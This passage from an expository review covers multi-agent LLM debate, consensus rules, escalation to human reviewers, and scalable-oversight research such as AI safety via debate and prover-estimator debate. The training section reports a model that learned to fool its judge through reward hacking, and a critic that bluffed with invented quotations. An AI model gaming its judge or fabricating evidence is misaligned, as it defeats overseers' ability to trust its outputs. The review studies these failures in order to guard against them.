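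A better override would let the verifier reject code but never approve it. The verifier's tests are part of the full set that determines the right verdict, so code that fails one of them is wrong even if all seven judges approve it. Code that passes them may still fail some of the other 80%. This override should therefore be able to correct unanimous panels without overturning any right verdicts. Similarly, a counterexample disproves a general claim, but a few successful examples don't prove it.

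An override can also use information other than the size of the split. Shu cites two results from *Minority Sentinel*. A language model that read the whole debate and could overturn the majority was right in only 42.7% of its overrides and lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. A more cautious classifier, trained on 22 features of the debate, was right in 81.2%, and the vote margin wasn't among its ten most important features. The classifier's result is encouraging, but this approach can only help when some agents still disagree with the majority.

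### Keeping the first answers independent

Designers can also try to keep answers varied during the debate. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways of reaching a decision, using three agents with different expert personas. Under the consensus rules, the agents talked until a majority, two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted. The table shows average scores for two sizes of Llama 3:

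| Dataset | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

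The voting averages leave out approval voting, where agents can vote for as many answers as they like. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the approval-voting debates on MMLU ended without a decision.

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model's results that consensus is better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. They suggest that consensus makes agents check each other's facts, while voting lets them follow several lines of reasoning.

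This rule doesn't hold up very well. Nearly all of voting's advantage comes from two datasets, MuSR and SQuAD. On MuSR, the smaller model had trouble following the prompt under consensus, and consensus did slightly better with the larger model. The advantage on SQuAD persists, but it comes from questions that the passage answers, and consensus was better at recognising those it doesn't. Consensus also led to an average of 1.42 rounds of discussion, compared with 3.38 for voting, so the decision rule isn't the only difference. One 70B model reasoning step by step beat both the consensus and voting averages on four of the six datasets.

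The experiments on variety are more useful here. In the default design, one agent proposed an answer and the others mostly polished it instead of offering their own. Kaesberg and colleagues tried four changes on StrategyQA with the smaller model. Similarity compares numerical representations of the agents' final answers, with 1 for identical texts:

| Design | Similarity of answers | Change in accuracy (points) |
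|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.888 | – |
| Every agent first drafts its own answer | 0.870 | +3.3 |
| Agents draft alone, then see only each other's latest solutions | 0.845 | +7.4 |
| Agents are told to be critical | 0.843 | +1.1 |
| Agents share reasoning but not solutions | 0.916 | −6.4 |

Telling agents to be critical made their answers as varied as the second drafting method did, but it barely improved accuracy. The source of the variety seems to have mattered more than the amount. This fits the ambiguity decomposition, since forced criticism can increase both the spread of answers and the individual errors.

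These gains come from one dataset and a weak model. Du and colleagues' standard procedure also starts with independent answers, so a designer who uses it already gets much of the benefit. The change matters most for designs where agents speak in turn.

After the debate, Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge the final answer. Agents that could read the discussion challenged it less often, by about 10% overall and 60% on StrategyQA, which is another reason to collect objections before agents read the transcript. But an agent's willingness to object is not much use if it can't find a better answer. The challenges in this test didn't improve the answers, and on the reasoning tasks they made about 3% of them worse.

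### When agents don't need a single answer

In some tasks, agents that disagree can each act on their own view. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones that respond to fires and floods on a ten-by-ten grid. Up to three disasters are active at once, and they can move or get worse. The drones have roles such as medical or infrastructure protection. After a discussion, either they all go to the location chosen by majority vote or each drone chooses its own. Coverage is the share of disasters that the drones contain within two rounds of the disaster becoming severe.

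| Arrangement | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Discuss, then choose separately | 0.952 |
| Discuss, then choose separately, with identical instructions | 0.892 |
| Choose separately without discussion | 0.843 |
| Choose at random | 0.754 |
| Discuss, then all follow the majority vote | 0.679 |
| One agent | 0.628 |

Wu and Ito take the gap between 0.952 and 0.679 as evidence that partial disagreement makes a group more adaptable. But drones that chose at random also beat the ones that voted. A vote sends every drone to the same place while the other disasters continue, so most of the gap probably comes from dividing up the work. A panel that has to give one diagnosis can't benefit this way.

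The other comparisons are more informative about disagreement. Discussion raised coverage by about 11 percentage points over choosing separately, and different roles added six points over identical instructions. When the disasters rarely moved, identical instructions worked slightly better (0.942 compared with 0.928), which suggests that varied roles are mainly useful when the situation changes.

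Coverage was highest when the drones chose locations that were on average about 2 to 3.5 squares from the group's mean position. It was lower when they all went to one place or scattered widely. Because disagreement here is measured as distance on a map, the result doesn't establish an ideal level of disagreement between agents about a fact.

Wu and Ito also built a simple mathematical model in which agents move towards their group's average and towards a shifting target, with some random variation. More random variation usually made the group worse at following the target. It helped only in a narrow range of settings, when the agents got strong feedback about where the target was. Their explanation is that the drones' roles give them reasons to go to different places, while random variation doesn't.

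### Disagreements about values

If a disagreement comes from conflicting values, there may be no correct answer for the agents to converge on. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose using the pattern of disagreement to decide what to do next. In their content moderation example, five copies of one model decide whether to keep or remove a post, each prompted to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

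The system checks whether enough agents reach the same verdict and measures how similar their written reasons are. Each post then falls into one of four groups, each with a default action. A platform can override the default, for example if the post is legally sensitive.

When agents describe a post the same way but reach different verdicts, they probably weigh values differently, so more discussion is unlikely to help and a person should decide. If their descriptions also differ, they may have misunderstood the post or may lack context, so the system should look for more information first.

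Wawer and Chudziak tested the groups on 600 posts from a hate-speech dataset that records how much human raters disagreed, and then on 1,000 posts in a follow-up, *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026). Human disagreement runs from 0 to 1:

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Default action | Human disagreement, 600 posts | Human disagreement, 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | Accept automatically | 0.64 (24 posts) | 0.59 (41 posts) |
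| Different | Agree | Accept and keep the different reasons | 0.35 (118) | 0.34 (197) |
| Different | Differ | Seek context | 0.75 (382) | 0.73 (635) |
| Similar | Differ | Send to a person | 0.78 (76) | 0.81 (127) |

Human raters did disagree most about the posts in the last group. But they also disagreed a lot about the posts the system would accept automatically, far more than about posts where agents agreed for different reasons. The group the system would accept is small, so its average disagreement is uncertain, but it is still a poor basis for automatic decisions. Agreement for different reasons looks like the better sign that a post is uncontroversial.

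The follow-up measured how well the groups identify the quarter of posts that people disagreed about most. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the groups, which combine the agents' votes and reasons, scored 0.72. The spread of the votes alone scored 0.66, and the difference between the reasons alone scored 0.68, so combining them helps moderately. With five identical prompts, the groups no longer did better than comparing reasons alone, so the method depends on having agents that represent different views.

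Remaining disagreement also doesn't show why the agents disagree. One post that Wawer and Chudziak discuss complains that "these people" are out of touch with reality and are ruining what the writer's own side has built. The agents focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while the ones focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. They may have been weighing protection against free speech, or they may have disagreed because the post doesn't say who "these people" are, and knowing that might have settled the matter. Wawer and Chudziak accept that both explanations fit, and that the model may have written its reasons to justify a verdict it had already reached.

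Even so, sending such posts to a person seems better than asking the agents to compromise. If the problem is missing context, a person can look for it, and if it is a difference in values, someone accountable for the platform's policy should decide.

### Conflicting facts in shared memory

Disagreement can disappear before a debate starts. Agents that work together over many sessions often share a memory, and when two stored entries conflict, the program usually picks one, such as the most recent, and gives the agents no record of the conflict.

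Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested the alternative of showing agents all the conflicting facts, with their sources and dates. Three agents answered questions about long conversations and debated for two rounds, and then a judge gave the final answer. For some questions, the researchers planted a later-dated false fact that contradicted the right answer, so a program that trusted the latest fact would choose the false one.

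On 122 questions with planted lies, showing the conflict raised word overlap with the right answer from 0.116 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system repeated the lie 7 times instead of 22, and the agents read only about 2% more tokens.

That result used a looser retrieval limit than Khan and colleagues had originally planned. With the planned limit of 40 stored facts per question, the program found the planted contradiction in only 12 of 51 cases, and the gain on questions with planted lies was 0.084. With a limit of 200, it found 40 of the 51 contradictions, and the gain on the larger set of questions was 0.340. A system can't benefit from a conflict it never retrieves, but the researchers chose the limit of 40 before seeing the data.

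The test also favours showing the conflict. Every planted lie contradicts the answer to the question, so the list of conflicting facts always contains the right answer, while the program that picks one fact often leaves it out. In real use, many conflicts would have nothing to do with the question, and sometimes every version would be wrong. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia articles, the gain over all questions was only 0.032 and wasn't statistically significant. All the experiments used one model.

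Giving the agents the whole conversation worked better than either method. It scored 0.609 on 100 questions, about half of them with planted lies, but used about 13 times as many tokens. Where that takes too many tokens, keeping both sides of a conflict seems sensible, since debate lets the agents weigh the sources instead of applying a fixed rule such as "trust the latest".

Khan and colleagues also tried a filter that rejected implausible facts before they entered the memory. It rejected only three of the 122 lies and, at the higher retrieval limit, lowered the score by 0.075. The filter rated facts as more plausible if they were about people and things already in the memory, which was true of every lie but only 53% of the right answers. A debate that admits only plausible objections could have the same problem, because a false claim about familiar things may look more plausible than a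 true claim about new ones.

### What it costs to act on dissent

Disagreement between agents is useful as a warning only if someone can act on it. In the follow-up moderation study, the agents' verdicts differed on 762 of the 1,000 posts. The system would send 127 of these to a person and look for more context on the other 635. The sample may contain more contested posts than a platform normally sees, but at rates close to these, the system would hardly reduce the workload. In the earlier study, about 40% of the flagged posts were highly contested among human raters, compared with a third of posts chosen at random, so most of the flags would have been false alarms.

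Reviewers also make mistakes, so sending them more cases can do harm. If a share e of the panel's verdicts are wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share f of the errors but spoils a share b of the right verdicts, the change in accuracy is

e × f − (1 − e) × b

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong verdicts but changes 10% of right ones to wrong. On the close votes in Shu's first round, where 34.7% of verdicts were wrong, the reviewer would add about 21 right answers per 100 cases. On the rest, where 14.5% were wrong, the reviewer would add only about three. If the reviewer instead changed 15% of right verdicts to wrong, accuracy on the close votes would still rise by about 18 percentage points, but accuracy on the rest would fall by about one.

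This is a good reason to set a threshold for escalation instead of treating every dissent as important. A designer could choose the threshold by testing how often the panel is wrong at each level of initial disagreement. The formula doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, because there is no error rate to measure. Neither moderation study tested whether professional moderators made better or more consistent decisions with the system's help.

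The reviewer also needs each agent's first answer, its reasons and any evidence it found, and may then only have to settle one disputed point. A reviewer who is told only that the agents disagreed has to work through the whole question again, so the panel has saved no effort on the cases where help was most needed.

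## Assigned opposition before a judge and in human groups

Two agents can also argue opposite sides in front of a reviewer, who then picks a winner. The reviewer hears the case for each answer instead of learning only that the agents disagree. Many of these designs use assigned opposition, in which a debater argues against a position because its role requires it. Most of the research comes from AI safety and aims to let a person or a weaker model supervise a model that knows more.

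### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so the original rules don't force either agent to lie.

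The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, agents trained against each other should learn to answer honestly, and users can accept an answer without running a debate.

In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists all the relevant factors, such as the weather or the beaches. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a point the judge can settle. An agent loses if it switches to a different argument halfway through.

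Another of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could go like this:

1. Alice says that 1–8 contains four primes and 9–16 contains three. Bob challenges 9–16.
2. Alice says that 9–12 contains one and 13–16 contains two. Bob challenges 13–16.
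3. Alice says that 13–14 contains one and 15–16 contains one. Bob challenges 15–16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob challenges 15. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one of them. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes 20 steps.

Irving and colleagues also show how much this could achieve in theory. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and suppose both agents play perfectly. Alice wins on question q if

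∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

She has an opening statement that leaves her with an answer to any reply Bob makes, and so on until the judge, H, accepts. The judge can use such games to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single agent presents an answer with its evidence, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct solution is quick to check.

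Their one experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time and the honest player won 85.2% of the games.

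In these games, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. This rule helped the honest player a great deal. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

### Whether judges choose better answers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could quote passages, which a program checked against the story. The researchers compared debate mainly with consultancy, where the judge can question a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

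| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, language-model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Persuasiveness seems to have helped the honest side more than the dishonest side when an opponent was present.

These judges lacked the text, so debate could help just by showing them the right quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added maths, coding and logic tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But where the judge wasn't missing a text, debate had little or no advantage over a judge that answered the question alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat,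 since the adviser is wrong half the time. Both studies used models that are now old.

#### People as judges

Later experiments tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic, and the rest began with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words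 per turn.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The evidence for debate is a bit weaker than this contrast suggests, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

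After the debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, although only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. A system could use these confidence ratings to decide which cases need further review.

#### Models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on models that judged them without any belief added to their prompts:

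| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could lower their accuracy more than raise it. When Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false belief into the prompt, accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, but still didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. The weakest judge lost the most accuracy, which is worrying because debate is meant to help weak judges.

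*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a proposer solves a problem, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

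| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. The changes in the last two rows aren't significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a designer could measure both of these conditions before using debate.

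The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so allowing one objection and no reply would have saved computation with little loss of benefit. This critic was also free to agree, unlike the second debater in Liang and colleagues' design.

On questions of value, there may be no correct answer for a judge to find. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. When answering directly, the models were often neutral if the prompt offered that option, but they were much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters. Judges of debates also tended to keep their initial view whatever the debaters argued. A ruling on such a question may therefore reflect the judge's prior opinion, even though it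 looks like the result of a fair debate.

### Training against a critic

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments skip the training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and receives a reward r, the share of eight judge votes that call the solution correct. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which sees the solution, argues against it and receives a reward of 1 − r.

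Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with one, and with the critic it stayed near its peak. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, which may partly explain why the model took longer to learn to fool the judge.

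The critic's opposition came from its reward rather than its instructions. One prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did so. By the end, it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It found real gaps but also objected to harmless ambiguities in the question.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

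With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy that debate achieved with the normal judge. A reply didn't help with the normal judge. A fixed limit on rounds is therefore riskier when the judge can't check objections for itself.

### Rationing contradictions

None of these experiments limits how many claims a debater may contradict. If an honest debater could contradict only k claims, an opponent could make k + 1 false ones, and at least one would go unchallenged. That claim could decide the debate if the judge accepts whatever nobody disputes. Raising k doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can always add another false claim.

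Irving and colleagues reply that a debater should win by showing that any one of the opponent's arguments is wrong. A liar then gains nothing from adding false claims, since each one gives the honest debater another chance to win. Human debating competitions instead penalise speakers who leave an argument unanswered, so human judges may need explicit instructions to follow this rule.

In theory, a single contradiction can be enough for very complex questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation laid out as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

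log₂ s + 3

bits, each of which is a single 0 or 1. With about a million gates, Alice's record is a million bits long, but the judge reads only 23 of them and Bob contradicts her once.

This works because the final answer depends on a chain of steps, and one bad step breaks it. An argument that combines many weak pieces of evidence may survive the loss of one. If ten studies support a drug and Bob discredits one, the drug may still work. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They warn that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

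The reply also assumes that the judge recognises a good refutation. Suppose a judge accepts a valid objection to a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly accepts an objection to a true claim 10% of the time, and one accepted objection decides the debate. If the critic can raise three objections instead of one, and the judge's errors are independent, an honest critic's chance of defeating a liar rises from 80% to about 99%, and a dishonest critic's chance of defeating an honest speaker rises from 10% to about 27%.

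A cap on contradictions could therefore protect honest speakers from many bad objections, but could also let more liars win. This protection is probably the best argument for a cap in a judged debate. The right cap would depend on the judge's two error rates, which a designer would have to measure first.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can only refute the decisive false claim if he can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this problem with another example about primes. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of her ten claims must be false. But nobody knows a fast way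 to factor such a number, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

If Bob challenges a range at random, Alice splits it into ten smaller ranges and repeats the tactic. He will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and lose. Allowing him more contradictions wouldn't help, because if he disputes all ten ranges, nine of his objections are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind also arose naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes (2020), so a debater can benefit from them without being an expert in cryptography.

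In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice breaks the problem into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false claims.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
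5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

At the last step, Alice's reward is

a × (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". She can also say that the probability is about right and get nothing. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check Bob's probabilities against each other.

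In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains the factor and that each range is 90% likely to be free of it. He thus gives no chance to Alice's conclusion that all ten are free. If she picks a range at random and says "too low", and a person could check it, her average reward would be

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

She can profit only if she knows where the flaw is. Bob defeats a hidden flaw by being accurately unsure about its location.

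The theorem shows that Bob can find suitable probabilities with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. The bound grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per step. This factor is about a billion for ten claims, so the method suits arguments that split into two or three parts at a time.

Another drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. The protocol guarantees her a win only if the argument is stable. Roughly, this means that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest ρ. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the claim is that a majority do, ρ is 4. For a proof of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000, because an error in any step would break the proof. A July 2026 revision of the work corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of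 stability.

The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is also small, at 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for d levels of debate, or 1/256 with ρ = 4 and three levels. These results concern idealised players, and a real model may struggle to learn from such a small reward.

### The limits these games already have

All of these games have limits, but most of them restrict something other than contradiction:

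| Limit | Example | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three turns of at most 100 words (Carro and colleagues) | How much each side can say |
| Evidence | One revealed pixel per debater (Irving and colleagues) | How much each side can prove |
| Judge's effort | log₂ s + 3 bits (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) | How much the judge has to read |
| Contradiction | At most k disputed claims | How many claims a debater can answer |

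The one-pixel limit comes from a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, see a photo of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel, but Bob can dispute any number of Alice's statements in words. If she lies about the colour of a particular pixel, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right. Irving and colleagues tried the game only informally, but found it very hard to lie successfully. A strict limit on proof can work because a debater needs to prove only the one claim that matters.

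A word limit can accidentally limit how much a debater can refute. If each turn has 150 words, an unsupported false claim takes 15 and a proper refutation takes 50, one debater can make ten false claims while the other refutes only three. This does harm if the judge counts unanswered points, but not if a single refutation wins the debate. A designer could reduce the problem by also limiting the number of new claims.

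The limit on the judge's effort has the clearest justification, because human time is expensive. This limit also doesn't require anyone to hold back an objection. In the circuit example, Bob can examine the whole record and choose his best objection, while the judge reads almost none of it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

Research on people may inform how much disagreement to allow. The usual way to assign opposition in a human group is to appoint a devil's advocate, who criticises the favoured plan whatever they really think. Schwenk's (1990) *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people given a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than those given only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival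 plan from opposite assumptions.

That comparison shows that an assigned critic can be better than no critic. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better thinking than any of the three. In another experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original view.

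Sincere dissent may work better because it takes some courage and signals that a person has a reason for objecting. A role-player sends no such signal, so the others can treat the objection as part of the exercise. Qian's forced objections had a similar result. The other agents used more critical language but hardly changed their answers. The causes may differ, though, because those agents didn't know the objection was forced.

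#### Dissent that brings out information

Disagreement can also help when nobody in the group starts with the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. For example, three people might all know the same four strengths of candidate A, while each knows a different two of candidate B's six. Each would prefer A, although together they know of more strengths in B.

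Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that began divided did so significantly more often, even when no member had first preferred the best candidate, and they did better still when one had. It made no clear difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another. The divided groups discussed the case more intensively, which explained much of their advantage.

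This is good evidence against suppressing early disagreement, but it depends on members having different information, which copies of one model with the same prompt and documents do not have. The result is much more relevant if a designer gives each agent different documents, though the agents then need enough rounds to share that information.

#### Whether moderate conflict is best

In two field studies of working teams, *When Too Little or Too Much Hurts* (De Dreu, 2006) found that innovation was highest when disagreement about the task was moderate. This gives only limited support for an upper limit on dissent, because innovation isn't the same as accuracy, and a team that argues a lot may be doing so because its work is going badly. The studies also measured conflict with a survey scale, which designers can't convert into a threshold for answer disagreement.

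Evidence from many more teams is less encouraging. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. Personal conflict and conflict about who should do what were both associated with worse results. Conflict about the task itself had almost no overall relationship with performance. That relationship was more positive when task conflict rarely came with personal conflict, when the groups were top management teams, and when researchers measured financial results or the quality of decisions.

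Because the average is near zero, the total amount of disagreement is by itself a poor predictor of how well a group will do, though disagreement can still help some groups and harm others. In human teams, personal conflict probably does much of the harm by causing resentment and loss of trust. Agents have no working relationship to damage in this way, so this reason for limiting arguments mostly doesn't apply to them.

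#### People and models after the same debate

In a rare comparison, Carro and colleagues had both people and models discuss the debates they had judged. Groups of two to four people talked for 3–10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the discussion brought no measurable gain, leaving it at 62.2%. Combining people's separate judgements by majority vote was about as accurate, rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

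Requiring panels of identical models to agree made them less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true belief in their prompts and some with a false one, read a debate and then had to reach a consensus. This requirement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% overall, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where two of the three judges had received the true belief. A judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% when the panel didn't have to agree.

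The mix of models affected who gave way. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides when the panel didn't have to agree:

| Panel | Minority with the true belief | Minority with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

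In the identical panels, judges with the true belief changed their minds more often than those with the false belief. The pattern reversed in the varied panels, although the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the identical ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

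The varied judges differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The prompt also supplied all of their opening beliefs, so even the varied panels were closer to devil's advocates than to sincere dissenters. An agent that reaches a different answer by itself, before it reads the others' answers, is probably the closest a designer can get to a sincere dissenter.
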